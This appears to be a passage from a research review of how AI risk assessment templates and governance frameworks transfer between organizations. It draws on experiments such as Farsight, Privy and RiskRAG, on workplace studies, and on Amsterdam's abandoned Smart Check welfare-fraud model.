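The law may become more important from now on because California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. Developers therefore have to keep the required sections but have a reason to promise less in them. Stelling and colleagues already found many phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions.

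None of these studies compared the wording of the frameworks, although it would be fairly easy to do. METR keeps links to earlier versions, so researchers could use fuzzy matching to find where each shared passage first appeared. A passage that appeared first in one company's policy and later in others would suggest imitation, while one that came from the Seoul text or the EU code would suggest a shared commitment or a legal requirement.

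## Controlled tests of templates and frameworks

Researchers test whether a form helps people notice risks by setting a task, varying the form or the system, and comparing the results. Comparing documents can show copying but not whether the form helped. Most controlled tests are small and use imaginary products, and one of the most relevant has no human participants.

### The NIST framework in a simulated lender

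Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, applied the NIST framework to two systems that a consumer lender might use. One was a model that scores loan risk, and the other was a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications and write up their reasons.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, played four members of the lender's staff: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the system owner, who looks after the system from day to day. Each had to deal with three hard cases:

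- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause and nobody clearly accountable
- drift, in which staff gradually use the system differently from the plan and rely on it too much

Five runs of every combination produced 120 responses, which a language model scored in a separate step. Every response received full marks for turning the framework into tasks that suited the role and for saying who was responsible for what.

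Scores varied more for fit, which meant that the framework targeted what was actually producing the risk. For full marks, the system's purpose had to be clear, its actual use had to be close enough to that purpose to judge by the same criteria, and the organization had to be able to reach the sources of risk, the evidence and the people who could correct problems. The scoring model received full marks for fit in all 60 responses, but the assistant did in only 33 of 60.

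Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to where the risk arises. A lender can check a scoring model's thresholds, error rates and records of overruled decisions. An assistant can influence which facts a loan officer notices and how the officer justifies a refusal, even if each sentence it writes is accurate.

Work had governance value if it made the organization better able to see a problem, make a decision or correct a mistake. Policies, dashboards and meetings did not count by themselves. The top executive's responses met this standard in all 30 cases, the line executive's in 18, the middle manager's in 6 and the system owner's in 3. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority, not to better reasoning. A system owner can monitor a tool but usually cannot stop people using it.

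The scoring partly guaranteed this result. A response earned credit only if a warning reached someone with the power to act and the decision came back to the staff who had to carry it out. The executives already had that power. Still, nine responses from the two junior roles met the standard.

The strictest test was whether the response described a concrete way to make harm less likely or less serious. Only 17 of 60 responses about the scoring model and 5 of 60 about the assistant passed. All 22 passing responses had governance value and full fit.

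| Hard case | System | Full fit | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak justification | Scoring model | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Weak justification | Assistant | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Disparity | Scoring model | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Disparity | Assistant | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Drift | Scoring model | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
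| Drift | Assistant | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Responses were best in the disparity case, probably because managers at every level recognize a possible discrimination claim. The drift case was harder to act on. The framework fitted the assistant well, but no response described a convincing way to reduce the risk.

These results suggest that a framework may not transfer well even between two systems at the same lender. A bank that has used a form successfully on a scoring model could fill it in just as neatly for an assistant and miss most of what matters. The small lender in the invented example may have one advantage, because a loan officer can warn the owner directly, but the simulation did not include an organization of that size.

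The study simulated staff instead of observing real firms, and the simulated staff knew their organization unusually well, including who could decide what. Simons and Broniatowski argue that this makes their test conservative, since even well-informed staff often failed to achieve governance value. That is reasonable for the later steps, but the same knowledge makes it hard to believe that real teams would match the perfect scores on the first step. The Dutch public bodies that carried out a FRAIA, for example, left about 30% of the answers incomplete.

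The design also lacks two comparisons an adopter would want. GPT-5.5 was always given the framework, so the study doesn't show whether it would have proposed the same tasks without it. The organization also stayed the same throughout, so the study tests transfer between roles and systems but not between lenders. Simons and Broniatowski want the next tests to use human teams and to vary how well the organization already governs itself.

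### How a form changes what people worry about

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* reports a classroom experiment with 38 university students. They worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team filled in one impact assessment form, either Microsoft's, Canada's or the US Chief Information Officers Council's. The teams assessed a fictional product, a lifelike video chatbot. Half treated it as a tool for screening job candidates, and the other half as a general-purpose product whose users decide how to use it.

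Before and after the exercise, each student listed the three issues that the developers should take most seriously. Students with the same form tended to add the same new concerns. Five who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping, and nobody with another form did. Several who used the American form, the only one of the three with a question about people under 18, began to worry about children. Some students also listed effects that nobody had mentioned beforehand, such as lost jobs.

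This is fairly direct evidence that a form can draw attention to risks its users would otherwise have given little weight. It also suggests that users of the same form will overlook the risks it omits, as the American agencies did with the DHS template. The experiment had no group that discussed the product without a form, and an hour of discussion would probably have produced some new concerns anyway. But discussion alone does not explain why the added concerns matched the questions on each form. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

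The forms worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot. Students said that some questions assumed a known purpose, which such a chatbot does not have. One student, confused by the Canadian form's score, wanted to go back through the draft and see which answers would lower it. A department close to a threshold might want to do the same.

### Generic guides and tailored tools

Other experiments compare a fixed document with software that adapts its suggestions to the product. In *Farsight* (2024), 42 Google employees who write instructions for language models tried to foresee the harms of several AI features. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three aids. Two were versions of Farsight, a tool in which a language model suggests a feature's possible uses, the people it might affect and the harms it might cause. The third was a document combining Microsoft's guide to harm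 modelling, which is separate from its assessment template, with an academic list of 20 kinds of harm.

Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summarizer without help. They then used their aid on a classifier that detects toxic text, and finally listed the harms of an article summarizer, again without help. People who had used the two versions of Farsight listed an average of 2.4 and 3.0 more harms in the last task than in the first, while those who had used the document listed an average of 0.1 fewer.

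Twenty-eight participants also tried a second aid, so the researchers could compare each person's results with both. People listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the document. However, the Farsight lists included harms that the software had written and participants had only selected, so the unaided tasks are better evidence of what people learned.

Longer lists of harms are not necessarily better. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the 989 harms from all the tasks, with three people rating each harm. Their ratings of likelihood and severity did not differ significantly between the aids. The raters also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If experienced raters disagree this much, an organization should not put much trust in a single employee's "high"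 or "low" on a borrowed form.

The generic document still helped some participants. Several said its list of harms worked as a mental checklist, and some began to think more about under-represented groups. After using it, more people started by considering how someone would use the feature instead of looking for technical faults. The unfavourable count may partly reflect tiredness, since the researchers suspect that three participants had little energy left for the last task because the document took so much effort.

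Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a transfer between firms, because Google staff used a Microsoft guide. But the researchers had combined the guide with another source and did not test it on Microsoft staff, so the result cannot show whether the guide worked less well at Google than at Microsoft.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare a fixed form with a tailored one more cleanly in *Privy*. They randomly assigned 24 people who build AI products, none of them privacy experts, to one of two versions of a privacy assessment. Both versions had the same steps and the same list of 12 privacy risks. One was an ordinary document, while the other added a language model's suggestions about the particular product. Each participant chose the three most important risks of a meeting assistant or a social media feature and proposed measures against them.

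Thirteen privacy experts, who did not know which form each assessment came from, then rated the results from 1 to 6. Risks written with the plain form averaged 4.06 for relevance and 4.49 for severity, while those written with the tailored form averaged 5.09 and 5.46. On average, then, experts slightly agreed that the risks non-experts wrote with the plain form were relevant. No group worked without a form, so the experiment cannot separate the form's effect from what participants already knew. It also did not measure how many risks people miss, because everyone had to name exactly three.

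In both experiments, suggestions about a particular product helped people more than a general list. But the suggestions were tailored only to the product, and the experts judged whether each risk was relevant to the product's purpose. If a suggestion tool's only input is that a lender has bought a loan-scoring system, it will probably produce the same kind of list for the small lender as for a national bank.

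The result could differ if the user also described the setting. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents software that takes a deployment scenario and generates examples of harm to different groups. Someone at the small lender would still have to think to describe the farming district and its winter gap in income, and anyone who did would already be close to finding the risk.

### Reports assembled from other models and past incidents

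Rao and colleagues found that most model cards leave the risk section blank or copy it, so they built RiskRAG to write better risk sections. It collects the risks that developers listed in the cards of similar models and adds risks from news reports of past incidents. A language model then drops the risks that do not apply and rewrites the rest for the new model.

Rao and colleagues first tested whether a model's risks can be identified from the model cards of similar models. For 215 popular models with risk sections, they compared the developer's own list with risks their software took from the ten most similar cards. The software found about 75% of the risks developers had listed. Only about 20% of the risks it retrieved matched the developer's list, but Rao and colleagues checked ten models by hand and judged most of the extra risks to be relevant ones the developers had left out.

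This supports borrowing for risks that come from the model itself, since two models trained on similar text are likely to share its biases. The test does not cover risks that depend on the user's organization, because the developers' lists rarely include them.

In the first user study, 50 software developers read a RiskRAG report about one model and the risk section of an ordinary model card about another. Each wrote an email asking a manager for permission to use one of the two models in hiring. The RiskRAG report was preferred by 74% of the developers. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks and 4.08 for clear advice on reducing them, compared with 3.40 and 3.08 for the ordinary card.

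The smallest difference was on relevance to the hiring task, 4.27 against 4.04, which could easily be due to chance. This question came closest to measuring fit with context. The developers therefore clearly saw the new report as broader and more practical, but not clearly as better suited to the hiring task. All of the developers were men under 40 living in the United States.

In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for tasks such as writing broadcast subtitles. They first chose from a short description, then read about a related incident, along with either the RiskRAG reports or the ordinary cards, and could change their choice. The RiskRAG report was preferred by 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals. With only 38 developers, 58% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

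Three members of the research team scored the written reasons for each choice. Developers and designers who had read RiskRAG reports named significantly more risks and gave better arguments, while the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance. Because the participants had just read a list of risks, the scores measure how well they used the report, not whether they could find a risk missing from it. The research team did not count harms found or prevented.

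Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choice after reading either kind of report. The drop was somewhat larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of more careful thinking, which fits the participants' comments. Confusion could also explain it, as some participants found the risk chart hard to follow at first.

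Preference is generally a weak measure. Bogucka and colleagues compared their impact assessment report with a plainer one that had nearly the same content. Theirs mainly changed the arrangement and added a list of benefits. Readers could prefer one report, but they could not find a risk in either that was missing from the other.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) study when a past incident is useful evidence about a new product. Their software compares a product with 2,034 incidents on eight features, including the technology, field of use, scale of operation and type of user, and on the wording of the descriptions. They tested it against a method that used wording alone. GPT-4o, a language model, judged the incident from their software more relevant in 86% of 246 comparisons.

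An incident from a different field can be useful. For a digital wallet, for example, the software suggested a case in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations and account details. The two products have little in common except that both hold sensitive information. The score should be treated with some caution, though, because GPT-4o also produced the ratings from which the software learned. A team member checked 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

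Tang and colleagues then watched 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, use the software to assess a product of their choice. The participants rated their assessment plans higher afterwards, but the study had no comparison group. Their comments, which are more useful here than their ratings, led the team to add 13 features to the comparison, including existing safeguards, the legal jurisdiction, vulnerable groups and whether a remedy is feasible.

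These are mostly facts about the place where people use a product, and the original eight features largely omitted them. An organization could use them as a quick test before relying on somebody else's assessment. The small lender would notice under existing safeguards that it lacks the appeals department the vendor's banks have. Under vulnerable groups, it would have reason to think of the seasonal workers in its district. With the extra features, the software won 91% of its comparisons, up from 86%, but Tang and colleagues had also revised the judging criteria, so the increase does not measure how much the features helped.

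### One questionnaire, several organizations

None of these experiments gave the same template to people in two different organizations and compared the risks they missed, which is the comparison an adopter needs most. Researchers could do this with two invented lenders that use the same tool, planting five local risks in each lender's records. Some teams would receive the vendor's completed form, some a blank form, and some only the records. If the number of risks found had a standard deviation of about 1.2 across teams, roughly 24 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one risk.

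A cybersecurity simulation provides a partial substitute. A professional assessment based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework costs $15,000 to $50,000, so small companies have good reason to look for a cheaper one. In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the same assessment on five invented companies in healthcare, financial technology, manufacturing, retail and software. They used two small language models, one general and one with extra training in cybersecurity, and repeated each assessment three times.

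The general model listed nearly the same threats for all five companies, including unauthorized access and data breaches. The specialist model identified the danger to patient records in healthcare and to industrial equipment in manufacturing, although its answers varied more from run to run. Both models received the same questions and company profiles, so the difference came from their knowledge. Much stronger models are now available and would probably give less generic answers, but a busy employee with no security training might do no better than the general model.

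Gupta and colleagues also tested a more elaborate version of their software at a real company, a health data business with 15 employees and nobody in charge of security. Three certified specialists each spent about two days assessing the company independently, and between them identified 13 distinct risks. The software found 12 from a questionnaire in under 15 minutes.

It could not have found a problem with physical access to the server room, which one specialist noticed during a visit, or a faulty setting that another discovered by testing the equipment. (Gupta and colleagues describe both misses but count only one.) Better questions might have prompted the company to arrange a visit or a test, but someone would still have had to carry it out.

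## Surveys, interviews and a case report from inside organizations

Surveys, interviews and observation are the best evidence of how people treat a template at work, where they have deadlines, clients and managers who may not care about the form. People in an experiment fill in a form because a researcher has asked them to. Much of the workplace evidence, however, consists of people describing their own work.

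### Similar steps, different decisions

Companies assess AI systems in much the same way, according to *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum. The non-profit consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop in July 2024, other meetings and one-on-one interviews. Companies took part anonymously, which probably made them more candid.

Most of the companies go through four steps. They decide that a system needs an assessment, gather information about it, weigh its risks and benefits, and choose and test measures against the risks. Most also consider uses the designers did not intend, and many repeat the assessment when a system changes or moves to a new setting.

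The organizations agree less about who decides. More companies now sort uses of AI with a matrix of risks and benefits, but they have no common way of passing the riskiest ones to senior staff. Some give one team responsibility for AI risk, and others divide it. This fits the prediction that paperwork becomes similar across organizations faster than practice does, but only loosely, because Berrick writes of "many" and "some" organizations without giving numbers. Members of a privacy organization are also likely to care more about assessments than other companies do.

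Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, reached many more organizations, surveying senior executives at 1,000 of them in about 20 countries in February and March 2024. They found significant progress on responsible AI but a gap between plans and execution. The results are now out of date, since companies have changed how they use AI a great deal in the almost three years since the survey.

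The survey cannot show whether organizations find their risks, because the team scored each company only on the risks its executives chose as relevant. For each of those risks, the executives said which measures were fully in operation. A measure in full operation earned 100 points, anything less earned none, and the average was the company's operational score.

Suppose a company recognizes only the risk of hacking and has all four listed measures against it. It scores 100, which puts it in the highest of five levels. A second company has the same four measures but also recognizes a risk of discrimination, for which it has none of the four listed measures. It scores 50, which puts it two levels lower, although it recognizes a risk that the first company missed.

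The sample also leaves out most organizations that depend on borrowed forms, because the team excluded companies with revenue below $499 million and looked for ones that had already identified AI risks or expected regulation. Several members of the team worked at Accenture, a consulting firm with an interest in the subject.

Executives may also describe a policy as if it were a practice. *Doing versus saying*, the study of large global firms, found that only a small minority had put responsible AI into practice extensively. Social pressure was associated more with designing policies, and competitive pressure more with carrying them out. A likely reason is that campaigners and journalists can read a policy, while customers notice whether a product works.

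Competition had a different effect on frontier developers, several of which weakened their promises to pause when rivals might not. Competition may encourage care when buyers can see the benefit, and discourage it when care delays a launch. If so, competition would do little for the small lender's seasonal workers, who are not the vendor's customers and may have no other lender.

### Answers that suppliers do not give

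Many of the companies Berrick consulted had trouble getting the information they needed from the developers of the models they used. Some suppliers keep it secret for commercial reasons. Others cannot provide it, because their training data are too large to describe in detail or they do not fully understand how the model reaches its results. Sometimes the company is talking to a salesperson who does not know the answer, or to a software vendor that never got the information from the model's developer.

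A borrowed form makes this worse if the organization that wrote it built its own models. Microsoft's teams can ask a colleague how a system was trained, but an organization that downloads Microsoft's form has to ask its supplier. Staff may then leave the answer blank or copy a sentence from the supplier's brochure, and a reviewer might blame them for carelessness when they couldn't get the information.

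Some companies told Berrick that suppliers had become more open, and one got answers by pointing to its legal duties and the supplier's reputation. A bank can do this because its regulators expect it to question suppliers. Berrick also suggests asking fewer questions, finding a technical person at the supplier, and considering another product if the supplier does not answer. The small lender could do the first two, but it has little power to insist on answers.

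Organizations also tend to scrutinize well-known suppliers less, although a supplier's reputation does not show who in the farming district will lose access to credit.

### One assessment for several uses

Some companies cannot assess every new use of AI separately, so they write one assessment for a group of "comparable" uses. The original version of Colorado's AI act allowed this for "a comparable set" of systems, but Berrick found little guidance on what makes systems comparable. The EU AI Act lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in "similar cases", also with little guidance on which cases are similar.

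Without a test of whether two organizations are comparable, people will probably compare whatever is easiest to see, such as the product's name or general purpose. By that standard, the small lender and the vendor's national banks are comparable because they use the same tool to score loans. A better test would compare the local facts that Tang and colleagues added to their incident software, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

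Companies also found it hard to know whether their measures had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Some risks are a matter of judgement, few risks have standard metrics, and systems often run in settings that nobody can fully predict. Berrick advises companies to compare their methods with those of others, who may not know whether their own methods work either.

### One charter, more than 50 businesses

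When a template moves between companies, the owner, industry and law often change together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a case in which the owner stayed the same. A multinational with more than 50 business units, in industries such as retail and hospitality, had issued one responsible AI charter for all of them. The paper does not name the company, but five of its nine authors worked for the luxury goods group LVMH.

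The researchers began in June 2024 with a selection of frequently used or high-risk systems developed in-house, such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. They sent out written questions, interviewed staff at headquarters and in the units, and read internal documents. They did not examine the systems' code or data, so the study relies on staff accounts and internal documents.

The charter left each unit to devise its own procedures, and the company was still developing a central check on compliance. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. Staff had tools for testing fairness and explaining a model's results, but did not know which ones mattered for a particular system. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit cared about the subject.

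Units applied the charter differently depending on their region and function. Expectations about consent and disclosure differ between countries, and units did not consistently test how their systems treated different groups of customers. Teams working on marketing, forecasting and customer service made different assumptions about how much risk was acceptable.

A good template should allow some of this variation. For example, a forecast of handbag sales needs less attention to fairness than a system that decides which customers receive an offer. But the same freedom lets a unit do nothing, and the researchers did not measure how much of the variation was adaptation and how much was neglect. Staff at headquarters could not easily tell either, because there was often no single route for reporting high-risk projects, and units dealt with incidents without telling the rest of the group.

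Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend a small set of compulsory practices for every unit, with central tools and training and local responsibility for applying the practices. The design is a sensible response to what they saw, but they have not tested it. Separate organizations that share a template would find this design harder to copy, because they have no shared headquarters to provide the training or collect reports.

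Public bodies show similar variation. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies of how public organizations put responsible AI into practice, to learn why similar measures succeeded in some places and failed in others. Audits, for example, led to accountability where regulation and staff capacity were strong, but became a formality in a fragmented organization.

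Impact assessments improved transparency and privacy protection while teams were designing a system. These gains tended to fade once the system was in use, because the organizations cared more about documentation than about acting on it. An organization could therefore pass the completion and detection stages and still lose the benefit later. Only three of the 21 studies covered impact assessments, and nine of the 21 came from Scandinavia, so the pattern is worth checking but not yet established.

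Training made some staff better at interpreting a system's results, but in other cases it led staff to rely on the system more and question it less. A training course that comes with a template therefore has to teach people when to disagree with the system.

### Staff who see nothing to assess

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a technology organization for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI). In 2023 they sat in on meetings and interviewed staff, collecting about 22 hours of observation. They had expected to improve the organization's templates and checklists, but found that the people who were supposed to use them saw little reason to.

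One data scientist filled in the parts of a design template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk assessment template only if the organization made her. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately said there were none for this project.

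The organization's governance team wrote instructions, trained and coached staff, and answered their questions, which is much of what the Dutch participants in the FRAIA pilots asked for. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught staff to think of AI harm as discrimination by race or gender. Staff whose system did not involve race or gender assumed it was harmless and did not consider privacy, safety or effects on other groups.

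The small lender's officers could easily make the same mistake. They might know the tool uses neither race nor gender and conclude that it treats everyone fairly, without thinking of people whose income stops in winter.

These observations come from one organization, and the researchers took notes because they could not record. They could have missed informal conversations in which staff discussed risks more seriously. The organization's own governance team was promoting the templates, so borrowing from outside cannot be the whole reason people ignore a form.

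The study also casts doubt on more favourable evidence. Nahar and colleagues distinguish "champions", who promote responsible AI because they care about it or because it is their job, from everyone else. Champions are more likely to volunteer for research on tools and forms, so a template that worked well for volunteers may be much less useful in an organization where a manager hands it to a reluctant engineer.

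The researchers tried to reach reluctant people by changing the examples and keeping the questions. They built a tool that imitates the fairness section of Microsoft's template and adds short stories of harm that a language model writes about the user's own project. In one story, a repair-scheduling system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

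The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not champions. Those who read the surprising, specific stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. Since both groups got the same questions, the difference probably came from the stories.

The software selected the most severe stories, which could draw attention away from dull but frequent problems, such as a few wrongful refusals every winter. The researchers measured reactions in a single session, so they cannot say whether anyone later changed a system at work.

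### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam provides the fullest public account of a system that went through several assessments and then a live trial. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank records or visit an applicant's home, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

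The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by reporters working with Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, explains why Amsterdam was careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to find suspicious claims for childcare benefits, and then wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

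Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, leaving out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, staff also completed a DPIA, an AI impact assessment, a security check and the FRAIA, which the city adopted from Utrecht University. The register gives a web address for the DPIA but not for the FRAIA, so its readers cannot see what the team wrote about fundamental rights.

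The city also consulted its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, members objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, and that the city would process too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. They also wanted more transparency and democratic control.

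The city removed the variables that might discriminate but continued the project, which its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. The council had raised a more basic question than these reviewers had, whether the city should build the model at all, and changing the variables did not answer it.

### What the tests and the pilot found

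Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, rounded here to whole numbers.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
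|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The second row shows bias against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. The third row shows bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. If one group's applications actually contain more errors than another's, no model of this kind can equalize all such measures at once. If a form's only question is whether the system is fair, an assessor could therefore justify either answer.

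Amsterdam decided to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as others to face one, so the city changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In a repeat test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. By the reporters' account, it flagged more people than the old process did and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

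The city's account is more favourable. openresearch.amsterdam describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced human screening during the pilot. That left no human decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

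The city could not settle the question of bias, perhaps because the pilot was too small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, a 22% gap between women and men would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if both were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it, and a few more months of data might have settled the question. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months.

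Some of the trouble was predictable. The city trained the model on past investigations, and more than half of those cases had deserved investigation. In ordinary work, staff had flagged only about 7% of applicants, so a model trained on such data was likely to flag too many people. The revised FRAIA of 2026 includes a question about whether training data represent the setting where the model will be used, which might have prompted the team to adjust the model's threshold in advance.

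The reporters also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city confirmed that it had not checked for this in its bias analysis. Amsterdam's older scorecard had treated parenthood as a risk factor, so the city had some reason to check. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction for nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and others.

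The reversal was much harder to foresee. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain it, and no form could have included a useful question about it before the city had live results. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, had warned in general terms that correcting one bias could leave others in place, particularly for people who belong to several groups at once.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be sure it could prevent unwanted discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

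The assessments alone did not lead to this decision. The city had completed them and still gone ahead, and the project ended 20 months after the Participation Council gave its advice. The childcare scandal also made any sign of bias politically dangerous. But the testing gave the alderman evidence to act on. A city that completed the same assessments but launched the model without measuring its errors would probably still be using it.

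### Questions, participants and the power to stop

Amsterdam examined how well people do the job without AI, a question most templates omit. Its data showed that human caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. When the city dropped the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that this choice had problems of its own.

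In Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks are useful because investigators normally look only at people they already suspect, so their files cannot show how often everyone else makes mistakes. The small lender could similarly have an officer review ten randomly chosen refusals a year.

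The Participation Council's experience shows how much depends on what participants are allowed to decide. Members identified the discriminatory variables and the proportionality problem from a presentation and discussion, without technical tests. They could change the model but not stop it, and after six months they stopped taking part. Gagua and colleagues found similar limits elsewhere. Technically confident participants sometimes set the agenda, and some organizations had no procedure for turning people's contributions into decisions.

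An organization that invites the people affected should therefore tell them beforehand which decisions are still open. The small lender could ask a farmworkers' group about the tool before signing the contract, while it could still turn the tool down.

Authority mattered most at the end, when someone had to decide whether a project should continue. Groot Wassink had the power to cancel the project, and the city had made preventing discrimination a condition for continuing. Officials who had worked on the model for years wanted more time, which is a reason to give the decision to someone else. The simulated lender's executives also had more scope to act than the people who ran the system. In the multinational, high-risk projects often had no clear route to anyone with the power to stop them.

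The experience of one city under unusual scrutiny is not enough to show that these changes would work for other organizations, and no study here compares organizations that made them with similar ones that did not. Still, they take little effort to try. Before the first winter, the small lender's owner could write a rule to switch off the tool if the officers reverse more than two refusals of seasonal workers, and make sure that the contract allows it.
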